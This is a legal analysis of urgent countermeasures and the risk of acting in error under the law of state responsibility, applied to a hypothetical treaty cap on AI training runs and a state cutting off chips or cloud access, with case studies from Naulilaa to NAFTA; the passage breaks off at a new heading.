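# Urgent countermeasures under the law of state responsibility, the risk of acting in error, and cutting off chips or cloud access over suspected AI training

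## What a state may do when it thinks another has broken the law

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally breach a state's own obligations but is excused because another state broke the law first and the act aims to make that state stop or repair the damage. It cannot involve force. A government might, for instance, stop honouring a trade agreement or freeze another government's bank deposits. It must normally first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though in urgent cases it may act after making only the demand. The excuse holds only if the earlier breach really happened, so a state that acts on suspicion takes a legal risk as well as a political one. Lawyers disagree about how much of that risk it should carry.

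Suppose a treaty bans any AI training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure how much computing went into a model. One party, the supplier state, sells advanced chips to another, the suspected state, and rents cloud computing to one of its companies. The supplier state's intelligence agencies pick up signs of a run above the limit, such as a batch of chips that nobody can account for and a jump in electricity use at one industrial site. These signs suggest a violation but don't prove it. If the suspicion is right, a few months of diplomacy may give the suspected state enough time to finish the run, but if it is wrong, cutting off chips or cloud access will hurt a country that did nothing unlawful.

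The case is hypothetical, because no treaty in force limits the size of training runs. The figure of 10^24 FLOP comes from a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Disputes under their limit are easy to imagine because it is low. By the estimates they cite, two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computing.

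Governments are still some way from anything of the sort. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the American and Chinese presidents reached no binding agreement on AI at their Washington summit of 25 September 2026. They planned only to keep talking and to discuss a system for notifying each other of incidents. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit, but do not cap training. Chatham House noted in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that even this compact would need the support of the United States and China.

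### The ILC Articles and their standing

The general rules on how states answer for breaking international law are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (the ILC Articles). The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, adopted them in 2001 after several decades of drafting, along with a Commentary explaining each Article. Both appear in the Commission's yearbook for that session (International Law Commission, 2007). Treaties and other law set states' duties, and the Articles deal with what follows when a state breaches one.

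The International Law Commission (ILC) Articles are not a treaty, but they carry weight because courts and governments treat much of the text as an accurate statement of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states consistently follow them out of a sense of legal duty. The compilation *Countermeasures*, which sets court decisions beside the Commentary, gives examples. In 1997, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, relied on an earlier draft of the Articles when it laid down the conditions for countermeasures in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia. Ten years later, in *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico*, an arbitral tribunal accepted the ICJ's position, "as confirmed by the ILC Articles", as an authoritative statement of custom.

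Governments have argued since 2001 about whether to turn the Articles into a convention, most recently in the General Assembly's legal committee in the autumn of 2025. According to the United Nations' summary, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, several delegations wanted to negotiate one, partly for the sake of legal certainty. Others feared that negotiations would reopen points that states had come to accept in practice, and some of them argued that the Articles already largely reflect custom. The committee settled nothing, and the Assembly will return to the question in 2028. The US Mission to the United Nations, in its *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025), credited the Articles with giving "useful guidance", which falls well short of calling them binding. Some delegations also pointed out that courts cite certain provisions less often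 than others. Lawyers for a supplier state would therefore be unwise to ignore the Articles, but they would have some room to argue that some of the finer conditions do not bind their government.

### Breach, countermeasure and retorsion

If two neighbouring states have an aviation agreement that lets each one's airlines land in the other, and the eastern state closes its airports to the western airline contrary to that agreement, the eastern state commits a *breach* (the full term is "internationally wrongful act"). A breach requires conduct, which can be a failure to act, that is attributable to a state and violates an obligation binding on that state. The general rule requires neither damage nor intent to harm, although a particular treaty may. The eastern state cannot defend the closure by showing that its own law allowed or even required it.

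Now the western state bars the eastern airline from its airports in return. Taken alone, this also breaks the aviation agreement. But if it responds to the first breach, is meant to reopen the eastern airports and meets the other conditions below, it is a *countermeasure* and the law excuses it. The western state, whose rights were at stake, is the injured state, and the eastern one is the responsible state. The western state could instead suspend a duty under an unrelated treaty, though the Commission thought a countermeasure more likely to be proportionate when it concerns the same or a closely related obligation.

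Or the western state might recall its ambassador and end a voluntary aid programme. These steps are unfriendly, but the western state never promised to keep an ambassador in place or continue the aid, so it breaks no obligation and needs no excuse. Lawyers call this *retorsion*. The Commission's examples include embargoes "of various kinds", so cutting off chips or computing services may also be retorsion if the supplier state has not undertaken to let them flow to the suspected state. If it has, in a trade agreement for example, the cut-off must be excused by an earlier breach.

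### The conditions for a countermeasure

Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions.

- The state that the countermeasure targets must in fact have committed a breach.
- The aim must be to get that state to stop the breach and repair it, and punishment is not a permissible aim.
- The injured state may suspend only obligations that it owes to the responsible state, so a countermeasure excuses nothing as against third countries.
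- The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question.
- As far as possible, the injured state must choose a measure that lets it resume its suspended obligations later.
- It may not use or threaten force, and it must go on respecting fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart.
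- It must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and any dispute procedure that applies between the two states.
- Before acting it must call on the responsible state to comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, with an exception to the last two for urgent countermeasures.
- It must end the countermeasure once the responsible state has complied, and suspend it earlier if the breach has ceased and a court with power to bind both sides has the case.

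A state can be right about the breach and still fail one of the other conditions, as Czechoslovakia did. Under a 1977 treaty, Czechoslovakia and Hungary agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube, but Hungary refused to complete its share. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. In the 1997 case already mentioned, the ICJ agreed that Hungary had committed an unjustified breach, but held that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate, depriving Hungary of its fair share of the river's resources. The Court considered the kind of right Hungary had lost, not just how the two sides' losses compared.

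Proportionality can be looser than this suggests. In the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration of 1978, France had refused to let Pan Am change aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure had a rather more severe economic effect, but the tribunal upheld it as not "clearly disproportionate" because the dispute involved a principle that mattered to American air transport policy generally, not just the losses on one route. The tribunal admitted that its judgment was very approximate, and one arbitrator had serious doubts. The case is encouraging for the supplier state, because a treaty against dangerous training would be largely about a principle. The Danube case is less encouraging, because chips and computing are also resources that a whole economy may depend on.

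Tribunals have also rejected countermeasure defences over the measure's aim or target. American companies brought claims over a Mexican tax on soft drinks, which Mexico defended as a countermeasure against American breaches of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement then in force. The *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal rejected the defence because it found that Mexico had not enacted the tax to induce American compliance. In 2008 the *Corn Products* tribunal also rejected it, holding that NAFTA gave foreign investors rights of their own, separate from those of their home state, and that a countermeasure against the United States could not take those rights away. This could matter for cloud computing, where a cut-off would most immediately harm a company. If a treaty gives that company rights of its own against the supplier state, the cut-off might be excusable between the two governments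 but still leave the supplier state liable to the company.

A further limit is that the Articles give the right to take countermeasures to an "injured State". A supplier state would probably qualify even if a secret training run did it no visible harm. Under a treaty that creates interdependent duties, such as a disarmament treaty, each party holds back because the others do, and the Articles treat a breach as injuring every party. A cap on training runs looks like a duty of this type. In other cases, a state may have a legal interest in compliance without being injured itself. The Commission declined to settle whether such a state may take countermeasures, and described the practice as embryonic.

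### Why the law allows self-help

This would be odd in most national legal systems. A landlord whose tenant stops paying rent may not take the tenant's car as leverage. The landlord has to sue, and the court will hear the case whether or not the tenant agrees. Between states there is often no such court. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, in a treaty or in some other way, and a state that expects to lose has a strong reason not to. The Commission justified countermeasures on this ground, as a form of self-help in a system where impartial settlement "through due process of law is not yet guaranteed". Without them, a state could break a treaty, refuse to go to court, and keep receiving everything the other side had promised.

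The obvious objection to self-help is that it makes each state the judge in its own case and favors strong states over weak ones. The Commission accepted this, writing that countermeasures are liable to abuse and that the factual inequalities between states make the danger worse. Chips illustrate the problem. A state that controls a large part of the supply can do serious damage to almost any importer, while an importer that suspected the supplier of running its own secret training would have very little to withhold in return.

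The Commission limited self-help to filling the gap left when no court is available, but it did not try to remove the inequality, which no set of legal rules could do. A court or tribunal with jurisdiction over a dispute can normally order provisional measures, interim steps that protect a party's rights until judgment. The Commission saw these as serving essentially the same purpose as countermeasures, so countermeasures must stop once the breach has ceased and the case is before such a court. The injured state may resume them if the responsible state then boycotts the proceedings or ignores the court's orders. On the wording of Article 52(3), a pending case does not by itself oblige the injured state to lift its countermeasures while the breach continues, so a suspected state could not keep its chips merely by filing a claim and continuing the training run. Several of the governments that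 favoured a convention in 2025 also wanted it to include dispute settlement, partly to prevent abuse.

None of this settles what the supplier state should do when it has only a suspicion and the suspected state denies everything. There are five main views. The Commission's view is that a state may act first, but must answer for its countermeasures if it turns out to have been wrong. Some lawyers would excuse a mistake that was reasonable on the evidence then available. A third view is that the problem mostly doesn't arise with chips, because a state that stops exporting them usually breaks no obligation and so needs no excuse. A fourth is that the state should have to wait until an outside body has found a breach. A fifth is that the parties to an AI treaty could include a special rule (*lex specialis*) stating in advance when one of them may act on suspicion and who pays if the suspicion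 proves false.

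## The case for acting before notice and negotiation

All five views concern a state that wants to act before anyone has settled the facts. Article 52 of the ILC Articles sets out the steps a state must normally take before a countermeasure, but in urgent cases the state may leave some of them until afterwards.

### What Article 52 requires

Paragraph 1(a) requires the injured state to call for compliance, and paragraph 1(b) requires it to give notice and offer to negotiate. Paragraph 2 allows the state, "notwithstanding paragraph 1 (b)", to take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights". This exception removes only the requirements of notice and an offer to negotiate. Even in urgent cases, the state must first call for compliance, and its measures must still meet the other conditions, such as proportionality.

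In practice the call takes little time. The Commission set no interval between the call and the notice, and its Commentary, reproduced in *Countermeasures*, allows a state to send them close together or at the same moment. If a government has already spent months complaining about the breach, its earlier claim counts as the call. The state also doesn't have to say in the call what will follow a refusal. On the wording alone, a supplier state could demand in the morning that the suspected state halt any run above the limit and explain where the missing chips went, and then stop a shipment that afternoon.

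That would fit the wording of Article 52 better than its purpose. The Commission wanted the target to learn of the claim and have some chance to answer before countermeasures began, and few governments could answer an accusation about a secret data centre in an afternoon. A tribunal would presumably ask why the supplier state couldn't have waited a few more days.

A bigger problem is that the call is itself a warning. The Commission excused notice in urgent cases because notice can defeat the measure, but a government that suddenly receives a demand about an undeclared site can also guess what may come next. Under the text of paragraph 2, the injured state must still make the call, though it can act very soon afterward.

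"Necessary to preserve its rights" covers two kinds of right. One is the right in dispute, which in the running example is the supplier state's right to have the other parties stay under the cap. The other is the right to take countermeasures at all, which is of little use if the target can first put itself out of reach. The Commission's example is a state in breach that keeps money in the injured state's banks and can withdraw it "within a very short time". Notice would prompt it to do so. Temporary asset freezes and temporary stay orders could therefore qualify as urgent, "depending on the circumstances". A state that buys chips could similarly protect itself by stockpiling them after a warning.

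Paragraph 2 seems to postpone notice rather than cancel it. The Commission wrote that a state may take urgent countermeasures "even before any notification", which implies that notification follows. Once a government has frozen the accounts, notice can no longer help the other side empty them, so there is no longer a reason to withhold it.

### Pan Am at Orly

The Commission based Article 52 on the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration, the dispute over Pan Am's change of aircraft in London. The United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) contains the award and a detailed chronology, which shows how much the United States had done before it took countermeasures.

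A 1960 exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the west coast to Paris by way of London. Pan Am had flown the route on and off until March 1975. On 20 February 1978 it told the French aviation authority that it would resume service on 1 May, with six flights a week in each direction and a change in London between a Boeing 747 and a smaller 727. The authority refused on 14 March because it read the 1946 agreement between the two countries as allowing changes of aircraft only on American or French territory. The American embassy asked the French Foreign Ministry on 22 March to reconsider, and the governments went on arguing.

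Pan Am flew anyway, and on 1 and 2 May the French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London with the passengers and freight still aboard, and Pan Am suspended the service. The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on the understanding that Pan Am could fly the route in the meantime. On 9 May the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, ordered the French airlines Air France and UTA to file all their schedules for flights to and from the United States. France accepted arbitration in principle on 13 May, but it protested against the order and warned that further unilateral measures would start a second dispute, over legality and compensation. On 31 May the Board ordered that, from 12 July, Air France would lose its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as Pan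 Am could not fly its own route.

The order suspending Air France's flights, the American measure at the centre of the case, never took effect. Legal experts from the two governments met three times in June and July, and on 11 July, one day before the deadline, the governments signed an agreement to arbitrate. The agreement let Pan Am make 95 flights each way between London and Paris before 10 December and required the Board to cancel its orders.

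France argued before the tribunal that a state may resort to such measures only when it has no other legal channel, and that arbitration under the 1946 agreement was such a channel. But the agreement provided only for an advisory opinion, and France complained that the United States had maintained its orders during the talks to push France into accepting a binding ruling. The United States denied applying undue pressure. It added that France's theory could not apply until international tribunals could order interim protection immediately, because a state accused of a breach would otherwise have no incentive to seek a quick ruling.

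In an advisory answer to this question, the arbitrators unanimously favoured the United States. They had some sympathy for a general duty not to aggravate a dispute during negotiations, but found no rule, either in general international law or in the agreement's own duties to consult, that forbade countermeasures while talks were going on. In their view, countermeasures could restore equality between the two sides and encourage them to keep negotiating. They also saw the danger of escalation, and said a countermeasure should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness" of the other side. A state that takes one should be moderate and make a genuine effort to settle the dispute.

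They treated arbitration in much the same way. Until a tribunal can act, a state may still take countermeasures, but it must do everything in its power to speed up the arbitration. The United States had proposed arbitration the day after the incident at Orly. Once the tribunal can act, a state loses the right to start new countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal can protect the parties through interim measures.

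The award is good authority for acting while negotiating, but much weaker authority for acting before any offer to negotiate. The United States had been arguing with France for about seven weeks when it issued its first order, and Air France had six weeks' warning of the second. The award also gives less support than the Commentary suggests for the requirement to first call on the other state to comply. The Commission wrote that the tribunal had stressed this requirement, but the paragraphs it cited are about the duty to negotiate, and France, not the tribunal, had argued for a prior formal request.

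### How the exception for urgency came about

The Commission changed its mind several times between 1996 and 2001 about what a state must do before taking countermeasures. The drafting committee's June 1996 text did not require negotiation first. The Commission added that requirement later the same summer, along with an exception for "interim measures of protection", a phrase from court procedure.

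| Text | Steps before full countermeasures | What the injured state could do sooner | Full countermeasures during talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting committee, June 1996 | A demand, by implication | No separate category | Allowed |
| First complete draft, 1996 | A demand, by implication, and negotiation | "Interim measures of protection" | Only once talks looked unlikely to succeed |
| Special rapporteur's proposal, 2000 | A reasoned request, notice and agreement to negotiate | Provisional measures, from the day of notice | Only if talks failed within a reasonable time |
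| Drafting committee, August 2000 | Call to comply, notice and offer to negotiate | "Provisional and urgent" measures, after the call | Barred while talks went on in good faith and without undue delay |
| Final Articles, 2001 | Call to comply, notice and offer to negotiate | Urgent countermeasures, after the call | Allowed |

The Commission had two reasons in 1996 for not making a state wait for negotiations before acting. A government in breach could drag out negotiations almost indefinitely, and some of the mildest countermeasures, such as freezing assets, work only if a state takes them at once. The Commission expected interim measures to be reversible, such as detaining property rather than confiscating it, or suspending a licence rather than revoking it. The licence example is relevant to chips because governments control their export through licences. The 1996 draft also gave the target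 state a right to take the acting state to arbitration, but the Commission later dropped that right.

In 2000 James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who prepared the later drafts as the Commission's special rapporteur, tried to keep the distinction between provisional and full countermeasures. His version was stricter than the final one in that even provisional measures could begin only from the date of notice. The Commission's debate that year was inconclusive, according to the United Nations report on the session. Some members thought it premature to give notice before any negotiation, and warned that telling the other state exactly what was coming might be counterproductive. Others wanted to protect the target more by barring the injured state from acting alone if the target agreed to negotiate or go to court. Critics also objected that nobody had explained how provisional measures differed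 legally from full ones, so in practice the two would have the same elements.

Crawford called his text a reasonable compromise between members who wanted a simple rule and those who wanted no countermeasures until negotiations had run their course. He agreed to delete the duty of notice, but the drafting committee put it back in August 2000 while allowing urgent measures without notice. *Fourth report on State responsibility* (Crawford, 2001) then set out governments' suggested amendments article by article. The final text of 2001 dropped the word "provisional" and the ban on full countermeasures during good-faith talks.

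Dropping that ban made the urgency exception much less important. Under the draft of August 2000, a state engaged in serious talks could take only urgent measures, so its lawyers would have fought hard to show that a measure was urgent. Under the 2001 text, a state that has made the call, given notice and offered to negotiate may take any countermeasure that meets the other conditions, without waiting for the talks to fail. Paragraph 2 therefore saves it days or perhaps weeks, whereas the earlier exception might have saved it many months. A supplier state that isn't sure its case is urgent could put the call, the notice and the offer into one letter and stop shipments soon afterwards. It would lose the element of surprise, but if the suspected state can't stockpile in that interval, surprise may not be worth a legal argument over urgency.

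### The freeze of Iranian assets in 1979

Days did matter in November 1979. On 4 November, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The United States demanded their release and sent two envoys, but Iran's leaders refused to receive them. On 14 November, Iran's acting foreign minister, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, announced that Iran would withdraw its money from American banks. Within hours, President Jimmy Carter signed Executive Order 12170, which froze Iranian government and central bank property within American jurisdiction. The freeze eventually covered about 12 billion dollars.

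The ILC Articles did not exist yet, but the US freeze on Iranian assets would pass most of the tests in Article 52. Washington had made its demand ten days earlier and Iran had not complied. Advance notice of the freeze would have been useless or harmful, because Iran was already preparing to move the money and the United States would have lost its strongest means of pressure. The freeze was also reversible. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran released the hostages and recovered much of the money, while other funds went to settle claims. The Commission did not mention this episode when it explained Article 52(2), but its example of withdrawn bank deposits closely matches it.

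The White House said the freeze order was meant to secure the claims of the United States and its citizens against Iran, which sounds more like protecting creditors than freeing hostages. The freeze probably still works as an example of a countermeasure, because claims for reparation also count under the Articles.

The precedent is of limited help to a state acting on suspicion, because Iran's breach was not in doubt. The occupation of the embassy was public, and Iran's leaders endorsed it. The United States had to act quickly to secure the money, but it knew that Iran had done something wrong. The supplier state would also have to act quickly, to stop the training run, and it would have to guess whether there had been a breach. Article 52(2) helps with the urgency but not with the uncertainty about the breach.

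### Secret responses to cyber operations

Several governments have since argued that even the present rules on notice are too strict for cyber operations. A state that announces its response to an intrusion gives the intruder time to move to other servers, and may reveal how it plans to get into the intruder's systems.

The British government has gone furthest. In a speech in May 2018, the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that Britain disagreed with the Commission and did not accept that a state must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. In a 2021 statement, Britain took the same view of the call to comply, which Article 52 requires even in urgent cases. Roy Schöndorf, Israel's deputy attorney general, said in December 2020 that states had no absolute duty to give advance notice of cyber countermeasures.

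Others reached a similar result within the Articles. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that a state should generally give notice, but could omit it when it had to act immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage. The French armed forces ministry also relied on urgency that year, as did Italy in 2021. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in 2020 that states differed on whether secrecy or urgency could remove the need for notice. Canada took a cautious position in 2022, leaving the exact scope of the duty to state practice.

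In 2017 a UN group of government experts failed to agree on a report about cyberspace, partly because Cuba objected to language on the right of states to respond, which it saw as a licence for powerful states to punish others unilaterally. In 2000, several members of the Commission had opposed any articles on countermeasures because smaller states would suffer from their abuse. With opinion this divided, it would be hard to show that customary law no longer requires notice, even for cyber operations.

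The British argument would not apply well to chips anyway, because it rests largely on the need to hide the response, and a customer will notice when its chips don't arrive. A supplier state might still want to skip the call to comply because a precise accusation could expose an intelligence source. That is a reasonable concern, but the state can be vague in its call about how it got its information.

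### When the urgency runs out

Article 52(3) rules out new countermeasures, including urgent ones, once the breach has ceased and a court with power to bind both states has the case. The injured state must then suspend existing countermeasures "without undue delay", taking only the time it needs to arrange the suspension.

The dispute must be "pending" before the court, a word the Commission read narrowly. If a treaty provides for arbitrators the parties have not yet appointed, the dispute is not pending until the tribunal exists, and appointments take time even when both sides cooperate. The UN Security Council does not count as a court because it is a political body. A tribunal hearing a claim between a company and the responsible state does not count either, although the Commission thought a state would rarely be justified in taking countermeasures during such a case.

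The rule makes sense only if the court can order provisional measures in place of the countermeasures, and the Commission assumed that any tribunal covered by paragraph 3 would have this power. Without it, the injured state would have no protection between the filing of the case and the judgment. Some members objected in 2000 that the rule suspends countermeasures automatically, even if the judges consider a request for interim protection and refuse it, and the final text does not address this objection.

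The Articles are more favourable to the injured state than the *Air Service Agreement* award on one point. The 1978 arbitrators thought that the right to start countermeasures disappears once a tribunal has adequate interim powers, whereas under Article 52(3) the breach must also have ceased before the right is lost. The Commentary moves slightly closer to the award, saying that once either party has invoked a third-party procedure, interim measures under that procedure "should substitute as far as possible for countermeasures". A suspected state would rely on that sentence, but the supplier state would rely on the Article itself and would have the stronger argument for as long as it could show that the training run was still going.

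A responsible state's claim that it has stopped may not be enough to end countermeasures. In a dispute with the United States and Canada over beef from hormone-treated cattle, the European Communities claimed to have brought their import ban into line with world trade rules. They invoked Article 52(3) to argue that the retaliation against them should end while the question was being litigated. In 2008 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body rejected the comparison with that article and pointed instead to Article 53, under which countermeasures may last until the responsible state has fully complied. World trade law has its own procedures for retaliation, so the ruling is only indirect guidance for a dispute over training runs. Outsiders in such a dispute would find it at least as hard to confirm that a government had stopped.

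In the Iranian case, the United States applied to the ICJ on 29 November 1979, and on 15 December the Court ordered Iran to release the hostages. Iran neither appeared nor complied with the order, and under Article 52(4) either failure would have allowed the US freeze on Iranian assets to continue. Paragraph 3 would also have allowed it, because Iran had not ended the breach.

The ICJ acted in sixteen days in 1979, which is quick by the standards of diplomacy and probably quick enough for a training run that lasts months. A court with jurisdiction over the supplier state's complaint could order the suspected state to keep its records and pause work at the site. If the suspected state obeyed, the supplier state would have most of what it wanted from a cut-off. But the ICJ could act that fast because both states had already accepted its jurisdiction in treaties on diplomatic and consular relations.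 If an AI treaty gave no court that power and the suspected state refused to consent, Article 52(3) would not apply, and the cut-off could continue as long as the breach lasted and the other conditions were met.

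## The rule that a state which is wrong must answer for it

Article 52 presupposes that the first breach happened. Article 49 makes this a condition by allowing an injured state to take countermeasures only against a state "which is responsible for an internationally wrongful act". Article 49 does not mention belief, suspicion or evidence, so a government that must decide within days on partial intelligence has to look elsewhere for the consequences of getting the facts wrong.

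### The own-risk rule

According to paragraph 3 of the International Law Commission's Commentary to Article 49, the Article presupposes "an objective standard", and a state that relies on its own assessment acts "at its own risk" and may incur responsibility if the assessment turns out to be incorrect. Under an objective standard, a later court would ask whether the breach took place. The acting state's honest belief or care in checking would make no difference. Joaquín Alcaide Fernández draws the same distinction in his annotated bibliography, also called *Countermeasures*. A state's "subjective" view that another has broken the law prompts the measure, but only the "objective" existence of the earlier breach can make it lawful.

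A countermeasure requires an actual breach, however strong or weak the evidence was when the state acted. Suppose the supplier state has strong evidence of a banned run and cuts off chips that it had promised to sell, but inspectors later find the missing chips being used for permitted work in a bank's data centre. The cut-off was unlawful from the first day because there was no breach. Now suppose the supplier state acts on little more than a hunch and inspectors find the banned run. The cut-off meets the requirement of a breach, although the government had no good reason to think so when it acted.

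The Commission wrote only that a mistaken state "may" incur responsibility. If the cut-off was retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, the supplier state incurs no responsibility for its error. Necessity or another excuse in the Articles might also apply, but mistake is not among the six that the Commission listed.

In footnote 746, the Commission rejected the view that a state's own opinion is enough to justify countermeasures. That view comes from a literal reading of the 1978 *Air Service Agreement* award, in which the arbitrators wrote that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation" towards other states, and that a state may respond with countermeasures to what it considers a violation. The Commission pointed out that the arbitrators went on to find that France was in breach, so they never decided that an unjustified belief on the American side would have been sufficient.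 On the Commission's reading, the 1978 sentence describes how countermeasures begin. A government has to make the first judgment because no court has yet made one, but that judgment does not bind a later court.

The requirement of a real breach is older than the Articles. At a conference in The Hague in 1930, all the governments that responded on the point held that reprisals, the older name for countermeasures, required an earlier wrongful act. The ICJ repeated the requirement in 1997 in the Danube case. The rule that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk appears only in the Commentary, but it follows from this requirement unless the law recognises mistake as a separate excuse.

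### What would happen without it

If a sincere belief that another state had broken the law were enough to justify countermeasures, a government that wanted to escape an obligation would only have to allege that the other side had broken one first. Courts could rarely prove that it was lying, and often it would be sincere, because ministers in a trade dispute generally believe their own lawyers. Both governments could then lawfully break their promises to each other, and neither would owe the other anything. A treaty on AI training would be especially weak, because any party could suspend its duties whenever it sincerely suspected another of cheating, and suspicion would be common.

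The rule also places the loss on the state that acted in error rather than on a state that did nothing unlawful. The acting state chose whether and when to act, and it knew how good its evidence was. Similarly, an English judge who grants an injunction before trial normally makes the claimant promise to compensate the defendant if the claim later fails, even when the claimant is entirely honest. No judge reviews the evidence before a countermeasure, so the reason for such a promise is, if anything, stronger.

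The rule doesn't forbid a state to act on suspicion. A government that thinks a training run is dangerous enough can act and accept responsibility if it is wrong. The drawback is that some governments with good but incomplete evidence will hold back, and some real breaches will continue as a result.

### Naulilaa

The oldest of the leading cases began in October 1914 on the border between German South West Africa, now Namibia, and Portuguese Angola, when Germany was at war and Portugal was still neutral. In *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), three Swiss arbitrators, Alois de Meuron, Robert Guex and Robert Fazy, reconstructed what happened from hundreds of pages of testimony.

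Schultze-Jena, a German district governor, led about twenty men to the border to ask permission to import food and to arrange a postal route to Germany. They camped just inside Portuguese territory. Their interpreter, Jensen, barely understood Portuguese. When a Portuguese lieutenant named Sereno told Schultze-Jena that he would have to see the local captain, Jensen led him to believe that the captain was at the nearby fort of Naulilaa. The captain was about fifty kilometres away. On 19 October the Germans rode to the fort with Sereno and found no captain. Sereno produced his written orders, which Jensen took for a letter that had just arrived. Schultze-Jena refused to go further and mounted his horse, and Sereno seized the bridle. According to every eyewitness except Jensen, Schultze-Jena then pointed his carbine at Sereno and another German drew a pistol. Sereno ordered his men to fire.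 Schultze-Jena and two officers died, and the Portuguese interned Jensen and a German soldier.

The German colonial authorities called it murder, and between 31 October and mid-November their troops destroyed a Portuguese fort and several smaller posts. On 18 December a larger force took Naulilaa. Germany later defended these attacks as lawful reprisals.

In their award of July 1928 the arbitrators rejected the defence because Portugal had not committed an earlier breach. They put the deaths down to bad interpreting, imprudence by Schultze-Jena and a gesture that Sereno could have taken for a threat. As for the two prisoners, a neutral state may intern armed men from a country at war who enter its territory. The Germans might have argued that the camp was on their side of the border, but nobody established that. The arbitrators wrote that the German authorities could have relied on this doubt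 to press for a courteous settlement, but could not treat the internment as a wrong that justified armed reprisals. Germany also complained that Portugal had expelled its vice-consul, but he was still in his post on 28 November, four weeks after the attacks began.

Even if there had been a breach, the arbitrators would have rejected the defence on two other grounds. The attacks were out of all proportion to the incident, and Germany had not first made a demand on Portugal. Germany argued that it had made one by sending news of the killings, unencrypted, to its own radio stations, but the Portuguese seem never to have heard the messages.

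The German belief was not absurd, since three men had died in or just outside a neutral fort where their hosts had been preparing them a meal. The arbitrators did not consider whether it was reasonable enough to excuse the reprisals. They were more lenient towards Sereno, counting his belief that he was under threat, which may have been mistaken, among the reasons why Portugal had done nothing wrong. But Sereno was an unarmed officer facing a carbine and had only seconds to decide, while the German colonial government had twelve days before its first attack.

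Another incident in the same award comes even closer to pure error. On 24 August 1914 the commander of a German post in East Africa attacked the neighbouring Portuguese post at Maziua because he wrongly believed that the two countries were at war. A rumour of war had spread through the colony, and the governor had ordered border posts to hold their fire while he checked it. He sent the order by wireless, which this post didn't have, and an ordinary telegram arrived too late. The attack killed the Portuguese sergeant in command and a local woman. The governor apologised at once and offered to return the captured weapons. Germany accepted responsibility in principle and disputed only the amount, so the arbitrators didn't need to rule on mistake as an excuse. They made Germany pay for the deaths, the injuries and the property, but not for a drop in the revenue of the company that ran the territory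 or for the troops Portugal sent, because Portugal had not shown that the attack caused either.

In 1930 the tribunal set Germany's total debt for Portugal's losses while neutral at about 48 million gold marks and refused to add punitive damages. Portugal then had to collect the money, and in 1933 another tribunal considered whether payment was compatible with the Young Plan, which had rescheduled Germany's war reparations (United Nations, *Execution of German-Portuguese Arbitral Award of June 30th, 1930*, 1933).

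The reprisals at Naulilaa were armed attacks, which a state today cannot justify as countermeasures, however serious the earlier breach. The case remains an authority because the Commission and the ICJ kept its first condition and applied it to peaceful measures.

### Mexico's tax on soft drinks

Mexico's case was much closer to a dispute over chips, because it was about trade and Mexico may have been right. NAFTA gave Mexico growing access to the American sugar market, but the two governments disagreed about how much, and about which version of the accompanying letters they had agreed to. Between 1997 and 2006 the United States admitted less Mexican sugar than Mexico thought it was owed. Meanwhile corn syrup, much of it from American-owned factories in Mexico, was replacing sugar in Mexican soft drinks, and sugar producers were going bankrupt. Mexico asked for consultations in 1998 and for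 an arbitral panel in 2000, but no panel formed. Mexico accused the United States of blocking it, which the United States denied.

In December 2001 the Mexican Congress imposed a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar. Bottlers switched to sugar almost at once, and orders for corn syrup collapsed. Corn Products International, an American producer with factories in Mexico, brought a claim under the investment chapter of NAFTA. The tribunal set out its reasoning in the *Decision on Responsibility* (2008) from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

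The tribunal rejected the countermeasure defence mainly because the company had rights of its own. Its second reason concerned proof. It had no power to decide whether the United States had broken its promises on sugar, because the United States was not a party and those promises lay outside the investment chapter. Mexico conceded this but argued that it was enough to have genuinely believed it had a reasonable prospect of proving the breach before a competent tribunal. It relied on the sentence from the *Air Service Agreement* award. Mexico's legal team included James Crawford, who had been the Commission's special rapporteur when it adopted footnote 746.

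The arbitrators rejected Mexico's argument because an earlier breach was "an absolute precondition" of countermeasures, and they quoted the own-risk passage and footnote 746 against Mexico. The party that relies on a defence has to prove it, so Mexico would have lost on this ground too. Mexico had also asked them to pause the case until the sugar question was settled. They refused, noting that the question was still open more than a year after the hearings.

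Mexico therefore had to compensate the company for discriminating against a foreign investor, and a later award fixed the sum at about 58 million dollars. The second reason was not strictly necessary to the result, so it is somewhat weaker as authority, but it shows how severe the rule can be. No tribunal ever found that the United States had kept its promises on sugar. Mexico's defence would have failed because nobody could establish that Mexico was right, and the rule treats that the same as being wrong.

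### Greece and its northern neighbour

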